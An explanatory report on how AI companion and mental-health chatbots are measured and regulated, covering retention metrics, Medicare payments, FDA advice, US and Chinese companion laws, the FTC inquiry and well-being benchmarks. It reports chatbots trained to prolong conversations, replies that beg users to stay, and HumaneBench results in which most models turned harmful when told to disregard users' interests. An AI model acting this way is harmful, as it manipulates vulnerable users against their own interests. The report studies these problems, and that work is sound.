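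*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes an older result that looks better for chatbots, in which four weeks of Woebot did no worse than a clinician-led CBT group. The review adds that the trial reported no significance testing, so the two treatments may have differed by more than the averages suggest.

### When a good result means leaving

In measurement-based care, the client fills in a short symptom questionnaire at every session. The clinician uses the scores to see whether the client is improving, without waiting for a trial, and to decide what to do next. Suppose Denise's PHQ-9 scores over six weeks are 16, 15, 13, 9, 7 and 6. If her score had still been 16 in the third week, her therapist would have tried something else. Since her score is now 6, they agree to meet once more in a month and then stop.

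England's NHS Talking Therapies program measures success partly by whether patients have recovered when treatment ends. It collects depression and anxiety scores at every session and counts a patient who began above the clinical cutoff as recovered if both scores are below it at the end. Under Chai's day-30 retention measure, a user who got better and left would count as a loss, the same as one who deleted the app because they disliked it.

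The two approaches can rank products in opposite orders. Suppose two therapy apps are each started by 1,000 people with depression, and a person counts as improved if their PHQ-9 score is at least five points lower after 90 days.

| After 90 days | App A | App B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Still using it, improved | 50 | 100 |
| Still using it, not improved | 50 | 300 |
| Left, improved | 350 | 150 |
| Left, not improved | 250 | 250 |
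| Left, no final score | 300 | 200 |

App B retains 40% of its users and App A only 10%, but 400 of App A's users are known to have improved, compared with 250 of App B's. App B could still come out ahead if all 200 of its users with missing scores had improved and none of App A's had. A company that wants to count departures as successes therefore has to find people who have left and ask them how they are.

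Discharge rate would be a bad target on its own, because an app could raise it by pushing people out early. Depression often comes back, and some people need support for years. A second questionnaire three months after someone leaves would catch many premature discharges. The PHQ-9 also has no question about loneliness, so Denise could score 6 and still lack the company she wants at dinner.

### Medicare's payments for improvement

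Medicare has begun to pay directly for improvement. Its ACCESS program, which started in July 2026, pays health care organizations that use technology to manage chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says the program "rewards results, not activities." According to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), an organization can earn $180 for a patient's first year of mental health care and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare withholds half until the year ends. Mondaq's *ACCESS Granted* reports that an organization can recover all the withheld money if at least half of its patients meet their targets.

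A patient who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more counts as a success only if the score drops by at least five points. This is a much better basis for payment than minutes of use, but it has the same kind of cutoff problem as the hospital survey. Someone who goes from 24 to 19 counts as a success while still seriously depressed, but someone who goes from 11 to 7 doesn't, even though 7 is below the usual cutoff for depression. Patients also have to supply a final score, so someone who recovers but stops answering messages can't count as a success.

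The target also counts improvement that would have happened without the service. If changes in the Therabot trial followed a normal distribution, about 45% of depressed people on the waitlist improved by at least five points in eight weeks, compared with about 70% of those who had Therabot. An organization that signed up similar patients and did nothing could come close to Medicare's 50% mark. Medicare's patients are mostly older, and a year is much longer than eight weeks, so the share who would improve without treatment could be quite different. CMS says it may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group, which would show how much of the improvement the program caused. It also asks each patient at the end whether they feel better, worse or the same, and uses the answers to check where the thresholds should be.

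### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, a product that its maker intends for treating a mental illness is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In November 2025 the agency asked its advisers to consider an imaginary case, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records what they wanted to see before such a product went on sale:

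- comparison groups that get more than a place on a waitlist
- results beyond the PHQ-9, including how well people function in daily life
- the rate at which the chatbot misses signs of danger
- testing that begins under a clinician's supervision

The advisers wanted the maker to track how people used the chatbot after launch and watch for overuse. Chai would check the same kind of log for signs of success, but the regulator would receive it as a possible warning. Insurers seem to have a similar concern. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the meeting that most digital mental health tools struggle to keep users, but generative ones may produce engagement without clinical value.

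The committee had no firm answer on what control to use. Law360 reports that Pamela Scott, an FDA official, asked for advice on reasonable control groups and on how to keep participants from knowing whether they had the real treatment. The advisers' views don't bind the agency. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed assessing generative AI devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, by first testing their competence and then confirming it in practice. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

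As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency had planned but not yet issued guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health products. A pilot program called TEMPO lets a few companies offer unauthorized devices to ACCESS patients while collecting data on safety and results. One of these companies, Limbic, provides CBT over the phone with an AI voice. The program could produce evidence from ordinary patients sooner than a conventional trial would, but the data will need a comparison group as much as Therabot's did.

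None of this applies to a product whose maker doesn't claim it treats anything. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's revised policy, says that wellness products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. At the November meeting, Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many young people with chronic conditions already use them for mental health support. For now, a company that sells Denise a chatbot as a friend needs no symptom trial, even if she tells the chatbot what she would tell a therapist.

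## What laws and benchmarks ask companies to count

A company that sells an AI companion as a friend can avoid the FDA's demands for evidence. But since late 2025, New York, California and China have regulated companions, mostly by requiring reminders, crisis procedures and reports. Researchers have also built benchmarks, standard tests that score a chatbot's replies, but almost none of these requirements or tests measure how users are doing.

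### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a product can do, not on how its maker sells it, so it could well cover ChatGPT. It excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service or productivity, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship. ElliQ resembles a smart speaker, but its purpose is to build a relationship, so it would probably count as a companion chatbot.

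Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
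- their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions

Only the first of the three items is a number, and the office will post it online. The law limits the report to these items, which don't include the number of users or conversations, so readers can't calculate a rate from the count.

Suppose a company handles a million conversations a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of them. The table shows what the company would report with each of two detectors.

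| | Strict detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the 1,000 it catches | 60% | 95% |
| False alarms among the rest | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Referrals that were needed | 600 | 950 |
| Referrals that were not | 100 | 9,990 |
| **Reported total** | **700** | **10,940** |

The totals alone don't show whether the second company had more users in danger, a better detector, or a detector that also sends a hotline number to users who say their homework is killing them. The law gives companies a reason to prefer the more sensitive detector, because a needless referral costs them almost nothing, while an injured user can sue over a violation for at least $1,000. But needless referrals can harm users. If Denise writes that she can't go on like this with her sister and gets a hotline number, she may stop bringing up the subject.

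Publishing the count could have the opposite effect. A company that worries about looking dangerous could make its detector stricter and miss more people.

SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't specify any. Clinicians could check a sample of referrals to estimate how many were false alarms. Missed cases are harder to find because, with the strict detector, a random sample of 1,000 conversations without a referral would contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers would find more of them by concentrating on conversations that the detector almost flagged.

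### What California dropped

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. The second count would have measured the product's own behavior, which a count of referrals doesn't. But crisis counselors often ask people directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and a chatbot that did the same would have made its company's figures look worse.

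That version also required regular outside audits and a summary of the findings on the operator's website, according to the California State Assembly. The final law does not require audits, so the state will depend on companies to count their own referrals correctly.

An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging people to use them more. The final law has no such requirement, so a company can still train a chatbot to prolong conversations, as Chai did, without violating it. The dropped clause would have been hard to apply because almost any improvement to a chatbot encourages people to use it more. A narrower ban on using conversation length as a training reward would have been easier to check.

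### Reminders every two or three hours

New York's law took effect shortly before California's. Both laws require a protocol for suicidal thoughts, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's, while California lets users sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The provision most users will notice is the reminder set out in New York State's *Notifications*. California and China also require reminders.

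| | Who gets the reminder | How often | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | At the start, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | The companion isn't human |
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Taking a break, and the chatbot isn't human |
| China | All users | After every two hours of continuous use | Time spent |

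Denise's usual 70 minutes would trigger only New York's opening notice. If she started at 9:40 p.m. and stayed until 2 a.m., she would get another notice at 12:40 under New York's rule, or reminders at 11:40 and 1:40 under China's. California's break reminder wouldn't apply because she is 58. According to Mondaq, New York's law also doesn't specify when one interaction ends and the next begins. A company could restart the three-hour clock whenever Denise takes a short break.

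New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people can know they are talking to an AI and still react as if it were human, and that the notice can interrupt this process before they become attached. That is a better reason for the notice than telling users that a companion is a machine, which most of them already know.

A company complies with laws requiring periodic reminders by showing them, even if users dismiss them without reading them. These laws set the longest allowed gap between reminders, so companies can test shorter ones. For example, a company could remind a random half of its adult users every hour and the other half every three hours, then compare how many in each group stop within ten minutes of a reminder. The next day, it could ask both groups whether they were glad they had stayed or stopped.

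More rules are likely. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists Connecticut's SB 5, along with the New York and California laws, as limiting what companion companies can do. A New York State Senate bill would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. Companies can also go beyond the law, as Character.AI did when it capped minors' use at two hours a day.

### China's ban on designing for dependence

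China's rules are the most ambitious. In the last days of 2025, the government released a draft aimed at addiction and other psychological harms (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). Five agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect on July 15. It covers services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide this kind of interaction.

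Under the full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not pander to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships. They also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into dependence. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. If a user seems too dependent, the provider must show a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI.

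The ban on certain goals comes closest to regulating what a company trains its chatbot to do, but it is hard to enforce because a company would list day-30 retention as its goal rather than dependence. To tell whether retention amounted to dependence, an official would have to examine the training rewards and then find out how heavy users were faring.

Compliance with another article would be much easier to check. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to obstruct the exit. An inspector could repeat the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues. People would sometimes disagree over whether "I'm off to bed" is a request to leave or just conversation, but a reply that begs the user to stay would be easy to recognize.

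Compliance depends mainly on reports that providers write themselves. Providers must assess their service before launch, after major changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers safeguards, training data, the handling of crises and complaints, and how many users the service has, how old they are and how long they use it. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that hasn't done a proper assessment.

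The rules set no limit on average use. They encourage companions for older people but don't require providers to ask whether users are lonely.

Fines under China's rules are small. They reach about $30,000 when a violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The power to suspend a service and app stores' duty to check an app's assessment before listing it probably matter more.

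*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with the two American laws. In Xin's account, the American laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and also tries to protect their other relationships. That difference helps explain why California counts crisis referrals while China asks about hours of use.

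### What the FTC asked seven companies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions for a study of AI companions. The FTC named Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. It did not include Chai Research or the maker of Replika.

The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* are more probing than anything in the state laws. Companies had to report monthly revenue from each companion product by age group and explain any connection they had found between revenue and measures of engagement. They also had to describe their plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and any features likely to do so. The order defines a chatbot's output to include messages sent to bring a user back to the platform.

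The FTC asked companies for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of time spent, month by month. This is a good choice because an average can hide the heaviest users. Suppose 90 of 100 people talk for ten minutes a day and the other ten talk for four hours. The average is 33 minutes, which matches neither group, while the median is ten minutes and the 95th percentile is four hours. Chai, by contrast, left its longest conversations out of its average. The FTC also asked each company how it defines a chat session, which would show whether a new session starts when a user takes a short break.

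The FTC required the companies to list the adverse effects they looked for before and after each launch, the measures and thresholds they used, and any safeguards they considered and rejected. The order defines harm to include effects of "extended or excessive use." The FTC also asked for research that linked a product to harm or to greater engagement.

However, a company that had never measured harm would have had little to hand over. The order also focuses on adverse effects, so even complete answers might not show whether the average user was better or worse off.

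The companies had 45 days to respond, but the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. It has since begun a broader investigation of AI companies. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported.

### Objections from companies and users

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Many of the bills copy measures from social media regulation, such as age checks and blanket bans, which Ambrose considers ineffective. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

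The trials strengthen this objection. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants, the benefit didn't depend on how many hours they had been using them. A three-hour reminder is based on the assumption that long use is the problem. Large companies can easily build a separate timer for each state, but a small company might have to build them with money it could have spent on testing its chatbot.

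Users also have reasons to object to these rules. An adult who spends a Saturday writing a fantasy story with a Character.AI character doesn't need a reminder that the character is an AI. The same reminder could feel cruel to someone who has just told a companion about a death in the family. Detecting dependence or suicidal thoughts also means scanning very private conversations. China's rules go further and require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. That could save lives, but it could also discourage other users from saying they are in danger.

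These are good arguments against badly timed reminders and intrusive detection, but weaker ones against measurement itself. A voluntary loneliness questionnaire doesn't interrupt anyone's story, and publishing the results would be a form of the transparency Ambrose favors.

### How INTIMA scores a reply

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they test the chatbot without involving real users. On one of them, INTIMA, general-purpose models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. To build it, Kaffee and colleagues picked 53 detailed accounts of AI companionship from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. They sorted what people described into behaviors, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people, and had three language models write prompts for each behavior.

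Another model, Qwen-3, then rates each reply low, medium or high on ten labels. Four labels describe ways of encouraging companionship, four describe ways of setting boundaries, and two are neutral.

In one prompt, the user thanks the chatbot and calls it "the only one who truly understands me." OpenAI's o3-mini said it was glad and "here anytime," but also that the user deserved care from the people around them. Google's Gemma-3 explained that an AI doesn't experience things as humans do, but said the message "really brightens my day" and asked what was on the user's mind. The table rates both replies using INTIMA's definitions. These ratings are illustrative, not Qwen-3's own.

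| Label | o3-mini | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Encouraging companionship* | | |
| Agrees too readily | Medium | Medium |
| Presents itself as humanlike | Medium | High |
| Presents itself as better than people | Low | Low |
| Tries to keep the user talking | Medium | High |
| *Setting boundaries* | | |
| Suggests talking to people | Medium | Low |
| Says it can't replace a professional | Low | Low |
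| Explains its limits as a program | Low | Medium |
| Resists being treated as a person | Low | Medium |

Both replies do some of each, so it helps to keep the labels separate. They also showed differences between models that a single score would have hidden. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person. When users described grief, loneliness or other troubles, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but o3-mini's results don't fit that pattern well.

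The labels can also penalize good support. A reply counts as trying to keep the user talking if it goes beyond a direct answer or a necessary clarification. Asking Denise what she had wanted to tell her sister might count, even though it could be the most useful part of the conversation. Longer replies also tend to show more of every trait. Training a chatbot to score well could produce one that gives one-sentence answers, asks no questions and always recommends calling a friend.

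### Models told to ignore users' interests

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests whether models protect users' well-being even when instructed not to. It uses 800 scenarios based on eight principles, according to Built In. All 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, ForkLog reports, but ten began acting harmfully after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 maintained their performance.

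This test matters for companions because many companies build them on someone else's model and add their own instructions. A model that scores well under normal conditions may do worse when a company instructs it to keep people talking, so regulators would learn more by testing the finished app than the model alone.

### How far to trust a model's judgment

All these scores depend on the judge model. Kaffee and colleagues report no comparison between Qwen-3's ratings and those of human raters. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reran INTIMA's scoring with three judge models instead of one, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.57% of cases.

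That sounds like strong agreement, but three-way splits can be rare even among judges who ignore the reply. If each judge picked low, medium or high at random with equal chances, all three would differ 22% of the time. If each instead picked "low" 90% of the time, "medium" 8% and "high" 2%, the figure would be

6 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.02 ≈ 0.9%.

A low rate of three-way splits could therefore mean only that most traits are absent from most replies.

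*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o, acting as a judge, with three human annotators. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed most closely on empathy and respectful tone, which are qualities of what the chatbot displays rather than of its effect on the user.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment over several turns. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored 800 conversations with eight chatbots. Across all conversations, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the correlation averaged only 0.47 and fell as low as 0.17.

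*CoMPASS* attributes the drop to a lack of variety in the scores. If nearly all of a model's conversations score about the same, small disagreements between judges can scramble their order. That is a fair explanation, and it means the benchmark can help a company choose between two models but is much less useful for finding the worst conversations with the model it has already chosen. Claude Sonnet 4 was both a judge and the simulated user in these tests, so as a judge it might miss the same problems it failed to provoke as a user.

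### Tests that last longer than one reply

INTIMA scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect a chatbot that starts well and gradually becomes possessive. Several 2026 benchmarks use a simulated user that responds to the chatbot, as OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance now do. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user can press further to test whether a failure persists.

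*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user trained on real data with identifying details removed. What this user reveals depends on how the chatbot behaves. A simulated Denise might mention the quarrel with her sister only after the chatbot had listened properly. The benchmark scores ten abilities, including "calibrated challenge," under which a chatbot would get credit for asking whether the sister was having a hard month. It also corrects for strict and lenient judges. If one judge usually scores a point lower than the others, its 3 counts about the same as their 4.

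When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, the rankings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. This consistency rules out luck as the main reason for a model's rank, but it doesn't establish that the top model is the best for lonely people, because a test can repeat the same error each time.

Even a long simulated conversation can't show how a user is doing the next day. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which tests companions using theories of adult attachment, acknowledges that its measures don't cover dependence in long-term use. *Position* (2026) proposes asking willing users how they are days or weeks later, and testing whether repeated conversations increase regret or deepen reliance. It also recommends rerunning the same scenarios after each update, which could reveal gradual drift that OpenAI's A/B tests could miss.

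Those follow-ups could also test the benchmarks. A company could randomly assign willing users to one of two models with very different *CompanionBench* scores, then ask everyone three months later about their loneliness and time with other people. If the groups fared the same, developers would have little reason to train for a higher score.
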